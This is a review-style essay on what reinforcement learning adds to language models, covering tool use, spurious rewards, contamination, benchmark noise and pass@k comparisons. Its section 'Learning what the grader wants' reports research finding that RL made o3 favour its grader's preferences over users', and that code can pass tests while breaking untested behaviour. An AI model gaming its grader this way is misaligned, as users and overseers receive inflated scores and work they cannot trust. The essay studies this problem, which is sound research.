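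RL can also reduce needless tool calls. BFCL includes questions for which none of the available tools is suitable, so the correct response is not to call any. In *ToolRL*, RL raised the share of correct responses to these questions from 56 to 85 percent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 63 to 77 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. In one example, a user asked for the slope of a line perpendicular to $y = 3x + 2$, and the only available tool found the critical points of functions. The trained model didn't call the tool and correctly answered −1/3.

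But for the smallest Qwen model, the share fell from 82 to 56 percent. Its initial score was high partly because it seldom called tools before training, even when it should have. The share fell to 18 percent with a different algorithm, PPO, and to less than 5 percent with the reward for longer reasoning. So a reward that improves the calls a model makes can also teach it to call tools when it shouldn't.

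More tool calls don't necessarily produce better answers. On a set of multi-step questions with a search tool, the original 7-billion-parameter model made 1.4 searches per question and answered 69.6 percent correctly. After RL, it made 1.6 searches and answered 72.0 percent correctly. The version that had SFT on 400 examples before RL made 3.7 searches but answered only 29.6 percent correctly.

Skill with familiar tools may not carry over to new ones. In the study by Hao and colleagues, every trained version of the smaller model did worse than the original on ACEBench's unfamiliar tools, even when using the call format from training. The best trained version scored 25.8 percent, while the original scored 31.6 percent. The version trained with SFT alone scored 24.1 percent in the training format and 0 percent in the new one, so the skill it learned by imitation depended on the format of the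 calls.

The results in *ToolRL* are more encouraging. On API-Bank, a separate test with 73 tools, RL raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.6 to 67.0 percent, while SFT on the same examples left it at 50.9 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RL raised the score by only 2 points, while SFT lowered it by 15. The training data in *ToolRL* were much more varied than the 300 tasks in the collapse study, and some examples gave tools random names so that the model had to read their descriptions. This variety is a likely reason for the better transfer.

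### When reinforcement learning adds more than imitation

RL's advantage over SFT in these experiments ranges from nothing to more than 20 points, and much of that variation depends on how good the SFT was. When Nvidia's models could copy both reasoning and tool calls from DeepSeek-R1, RL was only half a point ahead. In *SWE-Master*, SFT had already brought the model to almost 58 percent, and RL added less than 4 points. RL added far more in the work of Golubev and colleagues, where the only examples for SFT were the model's own rare successes. Good demonstrations, when available, can apparently do much of what RL does.

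Task length also seems to matter. A single function call leaves little to discover by trial and error, since the correct answer is already in the data. In a long task, a model has to respond to its own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely cover. This may be why RL added so much to SFT in *ReTool*, where the model had to write programs, read the results and correct its errors partway through a solution.

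None of these comparisons shows how much SFT could have achieved with equal resources. In *ReTool*, *SWE-Master* and the work of Golubev and colleagues, RL came after SFT, so the results show what RL added, but not what more SFT would have achieved with the same amount of computation. The Nvidia study gave both methods the same examples, but RL used more computation on each.

RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. The models in *ToolRL* and *Search-R1* could already write usable calls often enough to learn from rewards alone. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced a usable edit only 12 percent of the time before *SWE-RL*, and GPT-3 could not operate WebGPT's browser without demonstrations. A short period of SFT is the obvious way to start with such models, and long tasks may also need occasional SFT to keep RL stable. RL is therefore best suited to long tasks with a reliable check, where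 the model can already use the tools a little and there are few good demonstrations to copy.

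## Whether the training caused the gain

Most of the gains described so far were measured by testing a model before and after RL. The second score can be higher for reasons that have little to do with good feedback. The model may already have had a good method and needed only a little training to use it more often. It may have memorized the test. The researchers may have measured the first score badly, or the difference may be due to chance. Gains in commercial models are even harder to attribute to RL, because developers changed the pretraining, the RL, the tools and the thinking time all at once.

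### Rewards without information

If RL improves a model's mathematics because it rewards correct answers, rewarding answers at random should do nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that many academic studies of RLVR start from. (The first author is Rulin Shao, not the Zhihong Shao of *DeepSeekMath*.) Before RL, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. The researchers then ran GRPO for 300 steps several times, changing only what earned the reward:

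| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin toss contains no information about mathematics. The remaining 7.7 points depended on the reward being right. Rewarding wrong answers could still teach the model something useful. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was probably mostly sound, and the model had to finish its solution and state an answer to earn the reward.

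The effect depended heavily on the starting model. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly changed little or got worse with the uninformative rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

The researchers traced much of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no interpreter and had to invent the output itself. It got 61 percent of those answers right, compared with 28 percent of its answers in ordinary prose. RL with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to about 96 percent. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any RL. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct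 from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has, and the proposed explanation is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With random rewards, a token gets positive and negative advantages equally often, so the pushes up and down should cancel out. Clipping can upset this balance. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote its answers. If the probability has already risen above 0.60, positive advantages stop pushing it up, while negative ones still push it down. Below 0.40, the opposite happens. The probability therefore tends to stay near 0.50.

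A token that began with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 before the downward correction took effect, and no probability can exceed 1, so it never does. The upward correction still takes effect if the token's probability falls below 0.68. Over many updates, tokens that the model already strongly favored therefore become even more likely, whatever the reward.

When Rulin Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the steady gain disappeared, and individual runs rose or fell by chance. They also tried rewarding only answers without Python. The format reward then stopped helping, as the code explanation predicts, but the wrong-answer reward still helped on MATH-500, so other habits must matter too. Rewards for correct answers kept working as well. In the ordinary run that rewarded correct answers, the use of Python first rose and then fell as the model got better at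 reasoning in prose. This suggests that the model learned something from accurate feedback that it did not learn from the coin toss.

### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the training data. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, and gave the right final answer in 53.6 percent without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which are newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent.

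In this explanation, random rewards mostly make memorized answers come out more reliably. To test it, the researchers needed problems that no model could have seen, so they wrote a program to generate arithmetic expressions at random. The answers often have many decimal places, and a model would almost never match them exactly. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for an answer $a$ close to the correct value $b$:

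$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

If the correct value is 100 and the model answers 100.4, it earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.798.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

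The experiment shows that accurate rewards can produce gains that random ones can't. It is weaker evidence that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems differ from the old ones in other ways besides being new. Long arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a better method, so pushing the model towards the method it already uses most might not help there even if it had memorized nothing. Rulin Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate on familiar problems with different numbers, which memorized answers can't explain. But the model stopped using code when the story around the problem was rewritten, so it may have memorized types of solution as well as particular answers.

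*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a later paper on random rewards, argues that contamination does not explain its results because its training questions do not come from any of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test questions, so this argument does not address much of their case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices, and that this cannot replace an informative reward.

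*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a third explanation, that the strength of the starting model matters most. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal, and they report gains from random rewards on some models outside the Qwen family. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

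*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the view that the starting model and the prompt both matter. In one experiment, two versions of OLMo 2 received identical answers with identical random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens, and the result differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens.

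The competing explanations agree that a model with strong habits can improve under almost any reward, and that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful. Researchers can guard against both problems by adding a run with random rewards, training models from several families and testing on new problems. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in *Spurious Rewards*, the weak and uninformative rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

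### Low starting scores and answer formats

*Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues checked for understated starting scores, and its starting model is unusually sensitive to the prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the paper's team reports that, without any training, a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That is almost as much as the gain from training with coin-toss rewards.

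Wu and colleagues found one cause of the low starting scores. The official chat template wraps each question in user and assistant markers, and a base model does much worse with it because it wasn't trained on that template. Without the template, the base model scored about as high as the trained one. They conclude that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the template.

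Another cause of the gain is that training makes models repeat themselves less, which raises their scores even if their mathematics is no better. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated itself in up to about 20 percent of its MATH-500 answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter version in up to 40 percent, and a Llama model in only about 2 percent.

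That paper's main experiment was RL on a single problem. As a control, the researchers put the same problem and its solution into the untrained model's prompt, which raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent. RL on the problem raised the score further, which is evidence that it had an effect beyond the format. But comparing the RL result with only the 51.0 percent would have greatly exaggerated that effect.

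The grading software can also change the score. In multiple-choice questions, for example, a model may write the value of the right option instead of its letter. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), the software for Qwen2.5-Math searches the text for a letter if its first attempt to extract one fails. Software without this step could mark the same answer wrong. If the model then learned during RL to write the letter in the expected place, its score would rise and it would seem to have learned the subject.

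Published studies vary widely in these settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list maximum answer lengths from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of repeated tests ranges from 1 to 64. For a fair starting score, an untrained model needs a suitable prompt and enough tokens to answer, and it may also need a few worked examples.

### How much luck a 30-question contest allows

Suppose a model can solve half of all problems at the level of AIME and takes one contest of 30 problems. If the problems are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of the score is

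$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} = 0.091,$$

or 9.1 percentage points. About 95 percent of such scores will fall within 18 points of the true value, so a model whose true level is 50 percent could easily score 35 or 65. For the difference between two models that each take a separate contest once, the standard error is 9.1 × √2 = 12.9 points. A lead of 20 points could then be luck.

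Repeating the test removes only part of this error. If a model always solves ten of the 30 problems, never solves another ten, and solves each of the last ten half the time, only the last ten make its score vary between runs, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.25)/30 = 5.3 points. Averaging over 32 runs reduces this to 0.9 points. The rest of the error, 7.5 points in this example, comes from which problems happened to be in the contest, and more runs don't reduce it. Testing both models on the same problems helps, because a hard set is usually hard for both.

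*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports differences of up to 15 points between runs with different random seeds. That figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs rather than the standard deviation. By the same calculation, the standard deviation between runs on 30 problems cannot exceed 9.1 points if the model's answers are independent of each other.

Chance also affects training. Running RL twice with different seeds produces two different models, and testing one of them a thousand times doesn't measure how well the other performs. Developers can also inflate a model's score by trying many versions and keeping the one that does best on a familiar test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with RL did significantly worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and they suspect this kind of overfitting. Scores fell less for models trained with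 SFT.

### Learning what the grader wants

RL reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so a model may improve more at passing the grader's checks than at doing the task. In that case, the training did cause the higher score, but the score overstates the model's ability.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested OpenAI's o3 for this tendency. Graders usually reward what users want, so a model that writes code in the style its grader rewards may do so because users presumably like that style too. To separate these motives, the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents. The documents might state, for example, that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. Whether the model then writes list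 comprehensions or loops shows which preference it follows.

One experiment compared versions of o3 from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Each version went through the same procedure, so the additional RL is the most likely cause.

How much this affects a score depends on the task. An AIME answer is a whole number, so a model can hardly satisfy the grader without finding it. But a software repair can pass the available tests and still break something they don't cover, and an answer can meet a rubric's criteria without being very useful. The experiment did not measure how many points models gain this way, so there is no standard correction to subtract from a benchmark score. Researchers can check for the problem by regrading answers with tests or experts that had no part in the training.

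Faulty graders are a practical problem for developers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Many changes at once in the leading models

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI revised the set between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but neither luck nor answer formats can explain a rise of more than 90 points. The models did get much better at this kind of mathematics, though it is much less clear how much of the improvement was due to RL.

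Pretraining improved quickly over the same period. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of log-perplexity on its own code. Log-perplexity is the average of $-\log p$, which pretraining lowers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. These measurements use base models, so neither RL nor longer thinking can affect them. Pachocki argues that the many other methods of building AI are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

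Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, leaving out the figure for an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the fitted lines fall by about 0.10, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A large part of the progress on FrontierMath could therefore have come from better base models.

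The jump may be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary improvements may have reached its models at once. That would make the jump a poor guide to future progress, but the base models would still be better. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which gives them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured open models on code, web text and a mixture of other writing, and found that the type of text made little difference to his results.

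Lower loss does not always bring a matching gain in ability, however. Two broad indexes of AI capability show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

### The case that RL made the difference

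The best evidence on the other side comes from models whose pretraining loss was nearly the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, argues that loss misses the gains from RL. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures from the reply, with ability measured on an index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
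|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had similar losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Something other than pretraining must have produced most of these gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also write long chains of thought, so the comparison measures the combined effect of RL and additional thinking.

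Another argument relies on timing. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the horizon had been doubling every seven months, but doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The faster growth began around when developers started to scale up RL. The post predicts that the horizon will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, because RL will already take up a large share of the computing budget and won't be able to keep expanding as fast.

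nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, adds that the leading companies did not speed up together. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI, one cause would explain both changes. This is better evidence than a single change in trend, because any cause that affected the whole industry at once would have shown up at both companies together. It still rests on two companies and sparse data, and the date when Anthropic scaled up its RL is partly a guess. Other people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the help of coding agents.

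Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures, starting around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training had not focused on such tasks. If so, WeirdML V2 is a rough control, and its lack of acceleration supports the view that RL caused the faster progress on the other measures. But the test's restrictions may also have limited how much models could gain from more thinking and better tools.

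Epoch AI itself warns that heavier RL, greater use of computation for answering, and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Ord attributes more of the gain to longer thinking. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees, and one reader proposes checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does. Even if it doesn't, RL may not be the cause, since better pretraining can also lengthen the tasks a model completes at a given cost.

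Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open reasoning models comes from outside pretraining. He took 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. For a given base-model perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress did not depend on lower perplexity, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. That share includes the effects of SFT, distillation and longer thinking as well as RL. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading commercial models.

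A developer could separate the effect of RL from that of a better base model by comparing four models. It would apply the old and the new RL training separately to an old and a new base model, then test all four results with the same tools and the same limit on thinking. If the new RL training scored 20 points higher than the old on both base models, that gain would clearly be due to RL. If it scored 5 points higher on the old base model and 30 on the new one, the effect of each improvement would depend on the other, and it would make little sense to ask what percentage of the gain was due to RL.

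### Which results survive

The most convincing results use problems newer than the starting model. In *ReTool*, RL with a code interpreter raised the AIME 2025 score 15 points above its level after SFT. The score was averaged over 32 runs, so random variation in the answers leaves an error of only about one point. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, came out in 2024, so its pretraining could not have included the contest. In its first stage of RL, Golubev and colleagues' software agent gained 14 points on problems from May 2025 and 10 on problems from June. Both models had already learned the format through SFT, so learning it cannot explain the gains from RL. Neither study included a run with random rewards, but such rewards have had little effect on AIME 2025, which suggests that they would have produced much smaller gains.

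DeepSeek's RL run on the older Qwen2-Math-7B is also fairly good evidence that training caused the gain. The trained model scored 13.5 points higher on AIME 2025 than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. R1-Zero's gain is too large to be luck and remains large when measured from a stricter starting score. Memorized problems may have contributed, because its main test, AIME 2024, is older than its base model. But R1-Zero kept improving over thousands of steps, whereas most of the rewards in *Spurious Rewards* produced large gains within 50.

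Khatri and colleagues accurately forecast the second half of a training run. This is a different kind of evidence that the training caused the gain, because neither a badly measured starting score nor a lucky test would make such a forecast come true. The effect also extends beyond Qwen models. In *ToolRL*, RL doubled the Llama model's score, although SFT did too.

Smaller gains are less certain. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so *SWE-Master*'s 3.6-point gain after RL could be partly luck. Gains on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5-Math models are poor evidence unless the researchers also report the starting score, measured with a good prompt, and the result of a training run with random rewards.

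RL and longer thinking together very likely caused large gains in the leading commercial models in 2024 and 2025, based on the comparisons at equal pretraining loss. The rise in FrontierMath Tier 4 scores adds little evidence that RL helped, because base models were also improving unusually fast at the time.

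## New ability or more reliable use of an old one

Even when RL clearly caused a gain, the model may not have learned to do anything new. A test with one attempt per problem can't show whether the model solves more problems than before or solves the same ones more often.

Researchers therefore let both models try each problem many times and compare their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If RL only made the model more reliable, the starting model should catch up as k grows. Drawing exactly k answers per problem would give a noisy estimate. The usual method is to draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

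$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The model's score is the average over all problems. If 2 of 10 answers to a problem are correct, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 53 percent. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 49 percent here and tends to be too low.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Imagine a test with two problems:

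| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Before RL, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is $0.98^{256}$ = 0.6 percent for problem A and $0.99^{256}$ = 7.6 percent for problem B, so the model will very likely solve both. After RL, it always solves A and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems is about 33 times as high as before, but the starting model has the higher pass@k from 48 attempts onwards.

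### The evidence that RL adds no new reasoning

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They took models that other teams had trained with RLVR and compared each with its starting model. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and six tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, and most models answered each mathematics problem between 128 and 1,024 times.

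With one attempt, the RL models scored higher than their base models on every test, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Two RL models known for high AIME scores led their base models by almost 30 points with one attempt, but they also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

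The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems at several stages:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern held for individual problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

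Lucky guesses could produce such results, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems, those a model got right in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL model had at least one for 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 out of 6 problems (leaving out one unclear case), and the RL model for 4 out of 6.

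They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL model's solutions. These solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning from its teacher, while RL trains it only on its own attempts. This fits DeepSeek's finding that distillation improved a small model more than RL did.

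The argument that RL adds no new reasoning has four steps:

1. With enough attempts, the starting model solves nearly every problem that the RL model solves.
2. A correct answer shows that the starting model can reason its way to the solution.
3. RL therefore only made existing reasoning more frequent.
4. What happened in these training runs holds for RL in general.

### How often the curves cross

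In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), the statistician Chen Yang tested whether the crossings could be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k for neighboring values of k reuse the same answers, so a separate error bar at each k cannot show that two curves cross. Yang instead required strong evidence that the RL model was ahead at some k and behind at a larger one. Only one of nine published RL models met this standard at the usual limits on answer length, and it failed after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine came from the study by Yue and colleagues.

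The curves may cross even when this test fails to show it, because a test with 1,000 problems often misses a small loss. Length limits also distort the comparison. One starting model reached an 8,000-token limit in 31 percent of its answers, while its RL version reached it in 12 percent. The curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at 32,000 tokens.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 other competition problems with the higher limit:

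| RL model | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Reliable crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The losses are much smaller than the 9 points on Minerva, and the larger models had no reliable loss. But the argument holds as long as the starting model catches up, and in all four pairs it came within a point or went ahead.

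The totals also combine gains and losses on individual problems. DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and solved about a dozen that it had not. RL can affect equally hard problems very differently. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems the RL models no longer solved, more than half of their answers repeated a single wrong answer.

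*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to timing. If correct solutions to a problem are rare, the model may settle on a wrong approach before training rewards a right one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes at the expense of pass@k. AceReason showed no such loss up to 128 attempts, though one could still appear beyond that.

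To see what happens with many more attempts, Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems. Four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, a gap that chance could explain for any one copy. A copy trained with SFT on reference solutions was still 24 problems ahead of the base model.

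### Correct answers from bad reasoning

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer without a valid solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore propose CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). This metric counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct final answer and a correct chain of thought.

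The researchers used a smaller reasoning model to judge the chains of thought and checked some of its judgments by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model trained from it. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

Their theory explains how a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the model's attempts are sound, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. In a large GRPO group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

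$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for sound and flawed attempts. With $p$ = 0.2, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. A sound attempt then has an expected advantage of +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

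This explains better reasoning, but not reasoning that the model could never do before, because if $p$ is zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce. The experiment challenges Yue and colleagues more, because it suggests that many of the base model's late successes were guesses. However, it compares only one pair of models, and a judge that rejects untidy but valid solutions would favor the RL model. The hand-checked solutions are evidence against guessing, although there were few of them.

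Programming tests should help show whether lucky guesses explain the result, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook RL models on code too, but Yang found no reliable sign of this in two smaller models, at least up to 64 attempts. Guessing probably inflates pass@k on some mathematics tests, but it can't fully explain how starting models catch up with RL models.

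### Getting similar gains by sampling

If RL only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent, it should be possible to get the same result by sampling differently from the base model. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method draws a whole answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability of $x$ and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. This favors answers that are already likely under the base model.

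Suppose a model can start a problem in two ways. The first leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to two solutions with a probability of 0.3 each. Raising each solution's probability to the power $\alpha = 4$ gives weights of 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so the first solution's probability rises from 40 to 61 percent. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each choice of token separately. The weights at the first step are then $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, which cuts the first solution's probability to about 16 percent.

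Calculating these probabilities for every possible answer would take far too long, so the algorithm picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable each version is. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. The method needs no training or verifier.

Karan and Du report that this nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on a programming test unlike GRPO's training problems. The answers also remained more varied than the RL model's, so pass@k was much higher. If the result held generally, it would be strong evidence that RL mainly sharpens what the base model already does. The finding that random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B also suggests this.

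Later tests found a larger gap. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the same kind of sampling raised scores on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 points, but RL models still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. On AIME, the gap was about 5 to 14 points. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sampling aimed at this distribution beat lowering the temperature only when the base model already suited the task fairly well. Sampling can therefore reproduce part of what RL does, but apparently not all of it. The remaining gap does not prove that RL added a new ability, because the verifier supplies information about which of the model's likely answers are wrong.

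### Longer training and harder problems

The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short or too narrow for RL to discover much. Nvidia's ProRL project tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Its developers periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can change the model, and took other steps to keep the answers varied. They concluded that long training does expand the range of problems a model can solve.

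Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this problem by problem, with as many as 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Larger RL models also lost more problems than they gained, but by smaller margins. Two with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and 16 problems and lost 23 each. Even identical models would show some gains and losses by chance, but losses would not outnumber gains so consistently.

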